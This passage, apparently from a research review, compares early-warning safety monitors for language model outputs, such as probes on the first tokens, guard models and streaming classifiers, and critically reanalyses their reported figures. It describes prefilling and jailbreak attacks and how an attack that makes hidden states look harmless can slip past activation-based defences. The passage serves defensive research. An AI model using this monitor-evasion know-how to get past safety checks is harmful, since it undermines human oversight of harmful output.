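Here x is the prompt and S_k is the state of the generation after k tokens. For a prompt that produces a harmful response three times in ten, C_0 is 0.3. Suppose the model opens with "I" 60% of the time, after which the risk is 0.02, and with "Here" 40% of the time, after which it is 0.72. The average risk is still 0.3, but using the first token reduces the error rate of the best possible yes-or-no verdict from 30% to 12.4%.

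Huang and colleagues estimate C_k by sampling. They have the model continue a given opening 16 times, for up to 512 tokens each time, and a judge model labels the results. If 5 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the estimate is 0.31. Estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from estimates based on 128, and 3.6% of openings ended up on the other side of the safe/unsafe threshold. The sampling takes a lot of compute, but it is only necessary for training and evaluation.

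ProbGuard is a guard model rather than a probe, built on Qwen3 with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and, for each generated token, the 50 most likely candidates and their probabilities. It doesn't use hidden states, so the same guard can monitor different models. The largest version took about 36 milliseconds per opening and the smallest about 13.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the sampled risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups openings with similar predictions and compares the average predicted risk in each group with the average sampled risk. Lower is better for both.

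| ProbGuard size | Brier, k = 5 | Brier, k = 20 | ECE, k = 5 | ECE, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0227 | 0.0140 |
| 4 billion | 0.0195 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 | 0.0146 |
| 0.6 billion | 0.0241 | 0.0232 | 0.0412 | 0.0383 |

A Brier score of 0.0174 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 in the predicted risk, and a score of 0.0157 to an error of about 0.125. So reading four times as many tokens hardly changes how accurately the largest version predicts the risk.

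Twenty tokens are still a better basis than five for deciding whether to stop a response, because the target also changes with k. After twenty tokens, more of the openings will have a risk close to 0 or 1, and a guard can act on those with confidence. A guard that predicted C_5 perfectly would still have to guess whenever C_5 was 0.5. Huang and colleagues report calibration at different lengths but not how often a verdict at each length would be right, which is needed to choose k.

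At k = 10, ProbGuard had a better Brier score than all 13 alternatives on each of three target models and three datasets. Some alternatives did very badly, including a linear probe on hidden states that scored between 0.43 and 0.62. Lower is better, and a monitor that always answered 0.5 would score at most 0.25. The probe must be confidently wrong about most openings, probably because it learned a different task and nobody rescaled its scores, so this comparison shows little about what hidden states contain.

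Huang and colleagues run a better test that keeps the training target fixed and changes only the input. On Qwen3-8B, the Brier score was 0.0141 with the candidate probabilities, 0.0159 with only the tokens the model wrote, and 0.0886 with hidden states. The probabilities add little to the plain text here, although they help somewhat more on Llama. This complicates Wang and colleagues' conclusion that early text is a weak signal. Ten tokens of text seem to predict the risk well when an 8-billion-parameter model also gets the prompt and is trained on the right target.

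The poor result for hidden states is odd, because they determine the output probabilities and so contain at least as much information. The problem is more likely how the guard learned to use them.

Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard against six jailbreak methods on Qwen3-8B, stopping a response if the guard flagged its first ten tokens. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 53.8% of harmful requests from AdvBench and 37.8% of those from HarmBench. The largest ProbGuard cut these rates to 0.8% and 0.7%, while Llama Guard 3, the best alternative overall, cut them to 3.7% and 1.2%. However, Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate with these figures, and a guard that stopped every response would have scored 0%. ProbGuard's low Brier scores suggest that it doesn't stop every response, but they don't measure how many harmless answers it would interrupt at the threshold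 used in this test.

The predicted risk also depends on which responses the judge model labels unsafe. The judge model agreed with 94.3% of the labels in PKU, one of the datasets. But GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 rated as unsafe between 39% and 49% of the responses that PKU labels safe. A guard trained on their verdicts would predict much higher risks from the same openings.

### The claim that one token is enough

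Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, makes the boldest claim about detection from the first few tokens. The paper covers prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's how to", and lets the model continue. Mitra's probe averages the hidden states of the first five tokens the model generates and scores the average with a logistic regression. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system replaces the response with a refusal. The reported AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. On two of these models, a single token did at least as well as five.

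In a note dated November 2026, at the top of the second version, Mitra states that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the probe. The note doesn't describe the errors but refers readers to a separate list of known issues. Until someone repeats the experiments with corrected code, we can't use the figures to judge whether one token is enough.

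Even if the figures had been sound, "one token" would have understated how far into the response the probe was reading. In a prefilling attack, the model processes several words of agreement before it generates anything, so the response is already well under way when the probe reads the first generated token.

The original paper also contained warning signs, which may or may not be related to the errors. In one test of new attack openings, the judge that decided whether a response was harmful was given only the same five tokens as the probe. A phrase like "Sure, here's how to" could therefore lead both to label the response harmful, whatever came after it. The paper reported no false alarms on 50 ordinary harmless prompts, but when Mitra put the attacker's openings in front of answers to harmless questions, probes on an early layer flagged between 67.5% and 100% of them. These numbers come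 from the same paper as the disowned ones, so they aren't reliable either. Still, tests of probes on prefilled responses should include harmless answers with the same openings, because otherwise a probe can score perfectly by recognising the opening.

The note exempts one theoretical argument. If a defence steps in only when the model's hidden state looks different from those of harmless conversations, an attack that makes the hidden state look harmless will get past it, however often the defence checks. This is true almost by definition. Only experiments can show whether prefilling attacks have this effect, and the ones meant to do so are among those Mitra no longer stands behind.

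## What is the early signal a signal of?

When a probe flags a response at its first token, the response contains no harmful text yet, so the probe must be detecting something else. The model may have committed to complying or refusing, meaning its hidden state already makes one far more likely than the other. It may have planned its answer, meaning its hidden state carries information about content many tokens ahead. The hidden state may still carry the topic of the prompt, whatever the model writes next. Or the probe may have learned words and phrasings that are common in the harmful half of its training data.

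Benchmarks of harmful requests separate these explanations badly. Almost every real answer to such a request is harmful, so a probe that detected only compliance would look like a harm detector. Other cases separate them better:

| What the probe reads | Same harmful request, refused once and answered once | Same harmful request, answered twice, with one usable answer | "How can I kill a Python process?", answered |
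|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Answer scores higher | Same score | Flagged, if all training requests were harmful |
| Plan | Answer scores higher | Usable answer scores higher | Not flagged |
| Topic of the prompt | Same score | Same score | Not flagged |
| Surface words of the prompt | Same score | Same score | Flagged |

The two middle columns apply once the responses have started to differ. From that point, a probe can also learn surface words from the response, such as "Sure" and "Sorry".

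### Commitment in the first few tokens

Safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly at the start of its responses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, which have learned only to continue text. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At each token of an answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

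D_t = Σ_v p_chat(v)·log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

This quantity, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two models' predictions match. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Here" 0.1, and the base model does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

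Qi and colleagues also changed the openings directly. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Starting the chat models' responses with part of a harmful answer raised the rate from near zero to over 50%.

They trace this to the training data. Human writers rarely produce examples that start to help and then refuse. And a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation during training, so nothing teaches it to stop partway through one.

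If the opening largely determines the rest of the response, a probe on the first token could forecast harm well by detecting compliance alone. But these experiments concern the models' output probabilities and don't show what information a probe on the hidden states uses.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measured how much the first token affects whether a response is harmful. Like Huang and colleagues, they sampled responses to estimate how likely a given opening is to lead to a harmful one, but their openings were a single token long. For each of 100 harmful requests, they took the 100 most likely first tokens, forced the model to begin with each one and finish the response 100 times, and had another model judge the results. This takes up to 10,000 responses per request.

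Even without a jailbreak, a different first token could lead a model to respond harmfully to a prompt that had looked safe. Zhou and Wang examined the requests for which none of the 100 continuations from the most likely first token was harmful. For 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8, at least one of the other candidate first tokens led to a harmful response at least half the time.

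This is strong evidence that the first token matters, because the researchers intervened on it instead of only observing it. It is weaker evidence of how often models choose the risky openings. On Gemma 4, the average risk over the 100 candidates was 14.2%, but it fell to 3.5% when each candidate was weighted by how likely the model was to choose it. The judge also looked for attempted compliance, so the result concerns whether the model tries to help, not how dangerous the help is.

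How much the opening of a response determines the rest depends on how the model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a method that orders the training examples in stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The paper reports that the staged method made harmful tokens less likely throughout the response. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of this suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. A model trained this way could start to comply with a harmful request and still refuse, so a probe that detects commitment to complying at the first token should predict its output less accurately.

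### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A prompt's harmfulness and the model's readiness to refuse it usually occur together, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that one can occur without the other. They read the hidden states of three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the fixed tokens that chat software adds after it.

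For each position they computed two averages, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the cases where the model had made a mistake and calculated which average each hidden state h resembled more:

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and μ is the average for a group. At the user's last token, the hidden states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last added token, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

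The added tokens seem to contribute to refusal itself. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The other two models' rates fell by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

So a probe at the user's last token would mostly read the topic of the prompt, and one a few tokens later would mostly read commitment. An accurate forecast of harmful output needs both, as in Han and colleagues' two-part score. The difference between the positions may also explain why *EmoRSS* found that probes at the later position predict refusal better.

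Similar positions are also informative in the middle of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a partly written response and probes the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless responses are much easier to separate at these inserted tokens than at the last token the model wrote, and the separation improves as the response gets longer. The model may therefore have the information even when the probe's score on a generated token is weak, and the information may become easy to read only when something prompts the model to start its turn again.

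Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They took harmless requests and appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", to which the right answer is "No". Pushing the hidden state along the refusal direction still produced "No", since a refusal would also begin that way. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". This result is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a direction that merely correlated with harmful prompts would not be expected to reverse the answer.

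They also report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, and that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly affects the harmfulness signal. A probe that reads harmfulness could therefore keep working after either attack, but it would also flag harmful requests that the model refuses.

### Planning the answer

A model might represent more about its response than whether it will comply. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the prompt's hidden states. The two structural properties are the length of the response and the number of steps in a solution. The two content properties are which animal appears in a story and which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. The last two are whether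 an answer is correct and whether the model's stance on a statement matches the facts.

The probes predicted six properties of the response that the first token can't reveal. Across eight models, all six predictions beat random guessing, including on prompts from a different dataset. The probes also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it themselves. Within each model family, larger models were more predictable.

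Harm is not one of the six properties, so the study shows only that such planning is possible. It is also hard to tell whether the probe is detecting a plan or making a good guess from the prompt. Dong and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so every prompt had exactly one response. If a story opens at a pond, a duck is a reasonable guess, and a classifier that read only the prompt's text might make the same one.

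The results on correctness conflict with those of Ashok and May, whose probes did little better than chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Both findings may hold, since the models and datasets differ, but whether probes can predict correctness remains unsettled.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a broad plan, then attention to local wording, then growing clarity as the answer takes shape. But they didn't retrain their probes for the later positions, so, as with ForeSight's classifier, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the information had faded.

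They don't establish whether these representations influence what the model writes. If the representations have no influence, "plan" is too strong a word, even if the predictions are accurate.

### Steering along ForeSight's direction

The usual way to test whether a signal matters to the model is to change it and see what happens. Wang and colleagues did this with ForeSight, their first-token detector. They took the direction that separates harmful from harmless responses in a layer's linear classifier and shifted the first token's hidden state along it:

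h′ = h − α·u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. They kept the first token fixed, let the model continue from the edited state, and had the judges label the complete response.

| Edit to the hidden state | Classifier's harm score | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 79.3% |
| Away from harm | 0.338 | 70.0% |
| Towards harm | 0.650 | 81.5% |
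| Random direction | 0.401 | 74.4% |

The harm score can't count as evidence here because it comes from the classifier that supplied the direction, so moving along that direction is bound to change it. The real test is the judges' verdicts. By that measure, steering away from harm along the learned direction lowered the harmful rate by 9.3 points, while steering along a random direction lowered it by 4.9. About half of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering towards harm raised the harmful rate by only 2.2 points.

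Wang and colleagues don't report how many responses they judged, the value of α or any margin of error. The percentages would fit groups of roughly 30 responses, since 23 of 29 is 79.3%, 21 of 30 is 70.0% and 22 of 27 is 81.5%. If the groups were that size, the main result would be two fewer harmful responses. Assuming independent responses, it would take about 170 responses per group to distinguish a 9.3-point drop from zero at the usual 95% level, and about 800 per group to distinguish the learned direction from the random one.

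The experiment is therefore very weak causal evidence. Even a large effect wouldn't have shown which explanation is right, because the harmful rate would fall whether the direction represented harm or just made refusal more likely.

### Surface words

A probe can be accurate without detecting harm if its training data contain an easier clue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the same task.

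The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was 99.5% accurate on its own dataset caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Doda's probes caught nearly all the requests in both sets, so the choice of training data must matter a great deal.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On AdvBench, the Llama probe then classified only 20.6% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Evidently, much of what the probe had learned was the phrasing typical of harmful requests. Probes on other layers and more flexible classifiers failed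 in similar ways.

When the researchers asked the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. So the information must have been available inside the models, but the probe didn't learn to use it from these datasets.

A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in a model with almost no training. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested OLMo 3 7B at 39 saved stages of its training, starting from random weights. At each stage, their probe was the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. The probe already had a very high AUROC near the random start, before the model had learned anything about language or harm. Random weights still give different words different hidden states, so a linear probe on those states can work much like a word counter.

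Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. At the early stages, AUROC fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. The probe started near chance on the word-swapped prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which use the same sentence structure for both classes, and improved as training went on. Trained models seem to acquire a signal that goes beyond wording, but detecting it required carefully matched data.

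Their steering results are consistent with this. Directions from the earliest stages of training either made the finished model incoherent or failed to control how often it refused. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest, predictable effects, and those from after instruction training worked much better. All these directions had nearly the same AUROC on ordinary test prompts, although only the later ones changed the model's behaviour usefully.

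Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried to measure how much a probe can detect beyond what the words of the prompt reveal. XSTest suits this because its harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

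That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by a different method. There the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the harmful prompts, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes pick up something beyond individual words, but part of that is how harmful a prompt appears.

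Another problem is that a threshold set on one dataset may not work on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, it caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Some of the large drop in accuracy in *False Sense of Security* may have the same cause. The paper's figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they can't show whether the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

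Tsatsos's results also bear on commitment. The probes came from base models, which had not yet had the chat training that teaches models to refuse, so that training is very unlikely to have produced their signal. The same probes worked about as well on later chat and reasoning versions of each model, even though the direction separating the two classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

These three studies all test probes on prompts. A first-token probe trained on labels for the finished response is less likely to rely on the prompt's wording, but it can still do so. ForeSight's typical false alarm is a safe answer to a sensitive request, as one would expect if the probe partly detects the topic.

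### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful control is to hold the prompt fixed. A researcher would sample many responses to one prompt, label each one, and check whether the probe scores the harmful ones higher than the harmless ones. Since the prompt is the same, neither its topic nor its wording can explain a difference in scores.

Pooling different prompts can hide a complete failure on this test. Suppose prompt A leads to a harmful response nine times in ten and prompt B one time in ten, and a probe gives every response to A the same high score and every response to B the same low score. With ten responses to each prompt, the probe's pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each prompt its AUROC is 0.5, because its scores don't depend on the response.

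A first-token probe is also limited on this test because it gives two responses with the same first token the same score, however they end. At best, it can recover the risk that Zhou and Wang measured for each first token. The fair comparison is with a text classifier that is given the prompt and the first token and trained on the same labels. If the classifier does equally well, using the hidden state is more convenient and takes less computation, but is no more accurate.

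Wang and colleagues came close to this control in a resampling experiment. They took 25 prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful response and redrew the first token until ForeSight's score was low or the attempts ran out. In their printed example, changing the first token lowered the score from 0.71 to less than one in a million, so the score did not depend on the prompt alone. Of the 25 new responses, 17 were safe, but the paper reports no comparison with resampling that ignores the score. If each prompt led to a harmful response 30% of the time, random resampling would also have produced about 17 or 18 safe responses.

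A test that separates planning from commitment should compare only responses that comply. Experts could grade how usable the harmful content in each response is, and the probe would have to predict that grade before the content appears. A probe that detects only the commitment to comply would fail this test. Because some requests lead to more dangerous answers than others, the probe would also have to outperform a classifier given the same prompt and response opening.

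Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of its accuracy comes from surface words. Steering experiments need many random directions of the same size for comparison. Preferably, they would also use a task like that of Zhao and colleagues, where the competing explanations predict different answers.

Zhou and Wang's procedure could supply much of the data for the fixed-prompt test, since it already measures the risk for each of 100 different first tokens on each prompt. If researchers also saved the hidden state at each of those tokens, they could compare a probe's scores directly with the measured risks.

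## How much does reading more of the response add?

A monitor that reads past the first token can distinguish responses that start with the same token, and each further sentence gives it more evidence. Most of the gain seems to come early. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain by showing classifiers the same responses at increasing lengths, from the prompt alone to the full text in steps of 10%.

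### Accuracy from 0% to 100% of the response

Mishra and colleagues had seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answer the same 6,000 prompts and kept 41,944 responses. A language model judged 3.66% of them harmful. On a sample of 1,050 responses, it agreed with each of two human annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Whether a prompt got a harmful response depended a lot on the model. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A classifier given only the prompt assigns all seven responses the same score, so it can't predict which models will respond harmfully.

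The researchers fine-tuned five text classifiers on prompts with complete responses and scored each classifier by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall and is more informative than AUROC when harm is rare. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful responses in the test set.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full response |
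|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

After 30% of the response, the five classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of them, most of the gain came in the first 10%.

Those percentages are a little less impressive than they sound, because four of the five classifiers already reached 55 to 72% of their final score from the prompt alone. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, gained almost nothing from the prompt and ended up the most accurate. None of the five had been trained on prompts without responses, so a classifier trained on them might start higher.

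All five classifiers take text as input, so the curve shows how early harm becomes recognisable in the text. A probe on the hidden states might detect it earlier.

### Why guards trained on whole responses misfire on prefixes

A guard trained only on complete responses treats an unfinished one as if it were complete. For example, the opening "To build a pipe bomb" looks harmful on its own, but the next words could be "is a serious crime, and I can't help with it".

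Li and colleagues measured the effect on their FineHarm data. They fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then ran them after every token. The last column gives the macro-F1 of their Streaming Content Monitor, which also trains on individual tokens.

| Base model | Complete responses | Growing prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 96.4 | 93.2 | – |
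| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

For the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the whole loss came from false alarms. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model read growing prefixes instead of complete responses, the share of harmful responses it caught rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.7%, but the share of harmless responses it correctly classified as harmless fell from 98.2% to 79.2%.

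This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' good results on partial text. AUPRC at the 30% mark depends only on whether harmful responses score higher than harmless ones at that point. A streaming monitor can raise a false alarm at any token, so a classifier that ranks partial responses well can still stop far too many harmless ones.

The drop may be somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9 and required up to 10 flagged tokens before counting an alarm. Three of the four classifiers did best with both settings at their maximum, so stricter settings might have removed more false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter classifier also did worse on complete responses than the smaller ones, which suggests its training went badly and it is a weak baseline.

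*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in off-the-shelf guards. On its StreamSafe data, WildGuard and the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard both reached an F1 above 95 on complete responses. But when they checked the same kind of response piece by piece, each flagged about 45% of the harmless ones at some point. A version of Qwen3Guard designed for streaming flagged 12.6%. StreamSafe is probably harder than most datasets because it includes the model's reasoning, which often has to mention a harmful request before declining it.

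### Training on tokens and responses together

The Streaming Content Monitor has two scorers during training. One scores every token, and the other scores the complete response from the hidden state at its last token. The training loss is

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong scores for tokens and L_hol penalises wrong scores for responses, while α and β set the balance. The third term makes the two scorers consistent:

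L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

Here c_hol is the predicted probability that the response is harmful, and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it. If c_hol is 0.9 and c_tok is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If c_tok is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. When c_hol is close to 0, the penalty is nearly zero whatever the token scores are, so the monitor has to learn from the token labels not to flag harmless responses.

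Both scorers use the same features. Learning to judge complete responses is meant to shape those features so that the token scores reflect where a response is heading. Training on response labels alone led to frequent false alarms, and leaving out the consistency term lowered macro-F1 by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

At run time, Li and colleagues discard the response scorer and stop generation once the monitor has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising that number from one to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91, and four worked best.

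The monitor reached a macro-F1 above 0.95, and its alarm came after 18% of the tokens in a harmful response, on average. The F1 counts alarms at any position, so it doesn't measure accuracy at the 18% mark. The monitor also has to read a harmless response to the end before it can clear it. About half of the harmful responses triggered the alarm within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. A monitor that stopped reading at 10% would therefore miss about half of them.

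The token labels also mark harm that is already in the text, so alarms at 18% may not come before the harm.

### Checking after every clause

Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters that checks the text at punctuation marks. It splits at commas as well as at the ends of sentences, and the pieces average only about 10 tokens, so they are closer to clauses than to the sentences Yu and colleagues describe.

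A buffer holds back each clause until the guard has approved it. While the guard checks one clause, the language model writes the next, so the user sees text with a short delay and the model rarely has to wait. Yu and colleagues calculated the added delay for an average response of 160 tokens in 16 clauses, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel adds 36 milliseconds for models that write up to 160 tokens per second, because only the last check causes a delay. These figures are calculated from averages, and a busy server could be slower.

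The training data consists of about 60,000 complete and partial examples cut from about 9,000 conversations. An annotation marks the first unsafe sentence in each harmful response. Prefixes that end before that sentence are labeled "safe", while those that end in the next three clauses are labeled "unsafe", as is the full response. Much of the training therefore focuses on the point where a response turns harmful, which a guard trained on complete responses never has to locate.

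On WildGuardTest, training on prefixes raised the share of harmful responses caught by the end of the first clause from 53.9% to 83.5%, and by the end of the second from 61.3% to 88.7%. We would need the false-alarm rates of both versions to tell whether a lower threshold alone explains the gain. Yu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the advantage persists at later clauses, but a lower threshold would also catch more responses at those clauses.

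On average over five test sets, SentGuard caught 80.1% of harmful responses by the first clause and 90.5% by the second, and it flagged 7.4% of harmless responses at some point. The rates varied a good deal between test sets. On Safe-RLHF, it caught 96.4% by the first clause but flagged 15.2% of the harmless responses. On StreamSafe, where reasoning comes first, reading ten more tokens raised the share it caught from 54.6% by the first clause to 89.8% by the second.

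SentGuard counts the label "uncertain" as an alarm in these tests. That choice favours early detection at the price of more false alarms.

### Probes that accumulate evidence

The probe in Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) scores hidden states at every token, so it gives a direct comparison between reading one position and remembering many. It first combines the hidden states from several layers:

x_t = Σ_i g_{t,i}·h_{t,i}

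Here h_{t,i} is the hidden state at token t in layer i, and the weights g_{t,i} sum to 1. The probe computes new weights for every token because the most useful layer can change within a response.

The simplest version classifies x_t alone. A second version keeps several running averages of earlier hidden states, some short and some long. A third uses a small recurrent network (a GRU) that updates a summary of the response at each token. The table gives the average F1 on responses from eight datasets.

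| Version | Probe on Qwen3-8B | Probe on Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Running averages | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| Recurrent network | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Memory adds between 3 and 6.5 points. A hidden state can already draw on everything before it, so we might not expect this gain. Apparently a probe detects some evidence more easily in the states where that evidence first appeared than in the latest state.

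Alibaba then replayed the harmful responses that its probe had detected and recorded where the score first crossed the threshold. The score crossed it within the first 10% of tokens in 86.3% of these responses and within the first 20% in 92.3%. The probe scored every token in this test, but only every tenth token for the F1 figures. The two versions with memory flagged only 2.3 to 2.7% of responses in ordinary traffic, but that rate may not hold for a probe that scores every token.

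*PGuard* also tests the Streaming Content Monitor on datasets other than the one it was trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 0.973 on FineHarm, which agrees with Li and colleagues' figure and suggests that Alibaba ran it correctly. Its average F1 over the eight datasets was 0.782, with 0.646 on S-Eval and 0.590 on XSTest. So the result above 0.95 holds for responses like those it was trained on, and the 18% figure may not carry over to other data either.

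*AERIC* describes a much smaller probe for implicit harm, such as polite advice that is nonetheless dangerous. It has three linear scorers with 387 trained parameters in total. The first forecasts: its training label is 1 if harm begins within the next 16 tokens and 0 otherwise. If the onset is at token 120, tokens 104 to 120 are positive examples. The second recognises safe and supportive continuations, since a caring answer about self-harm can otherwise look alarming. The third compares the current hidden state with a summary of the prompt and has learned from pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. The combined score is

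g_t = f_t − a·c_t + b·r_t

where f_t is the forecast, c_t the evidence of support, r_t the drift from the prompt, and a and b are fixed weights.

The AUROCs below use the score at the end of the response. On Harmful Advice, a set of good and bad advice, the forecast alone reached 0.687. Adding the support scorer raised this to 0.843, and adding the third scorer raised it to 0.858. The streaming Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters scored 0.822. On DiaSafety, where harm depends on the conversation, the full probe scored 0.714 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.683, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this kind of harm, a monitor that has read the whole response still often ranks a harmless response above a harmful one.

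A second test measured how soon the probe flagged a response. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 10% of safe responses in separate data, then had two models answer harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench. The table gives the share of responses the probe had flagged by each token position.

| Requests and model | Token 8 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 |
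|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| HarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 34.4% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 46.6% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 73.6% |

Reading eight times as many tokens adds only 5 to 12 points. But the test's responses weren't labelled as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell which alarms were correct. A monitor that only recognised harmful requests would also raise most of its alarms immediately. On the same HarmBench responses from Qwen3-8B, the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 10.6% by token 64 and WildGuard flagged 14.4%. Either these guards missed many harmful responses, or many of the responses were harmless despite a system prompt instructing the model not to refuse.

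The alarms withheld an average of 23.5 to 41.9 tokens per response, depending on the model and the requests. If unflagged responses count as zero in this average, flagged responses lost at most about 50 to 60 tokens on average. Since most alarms came by token 8, the flagged responses must typically have been well below the 128-token limit.

The probe increased generation time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for the streaming Qwen3Guard. Running WildGuard on the growing text every eight tokens increased generation time by 216.7%. The test covered 63 prompts with up to 64 generated tokens, and the times include generating and checking the text. A buffer like SentGuard's could hide much of a guard's delay from the user, but it wouldn't reduce the computation.

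### Converting shares into token counts

SentGuard's results show that the share of a response read before the alarm can be misleading. Yu and colleagues report this share and the number of tokens saved by stopping there. Dividing the tokens saved by the share left unread gives the average response length. On BeaverTails, for example, SentGuard read 26.7% and saved 64 tokens, so the average harmful response had about 64 / 0.733 = 87 tokens.

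Li and colleagues publish word counts, which convert only roughly into tokens. The last row assumes 1.3 tokens per word.

| Monitor and test set | Average length of a harmful response | Share read at the alarm | Amount read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, BeaverTails | 87 tokens | 26.7% | 23 tokens |
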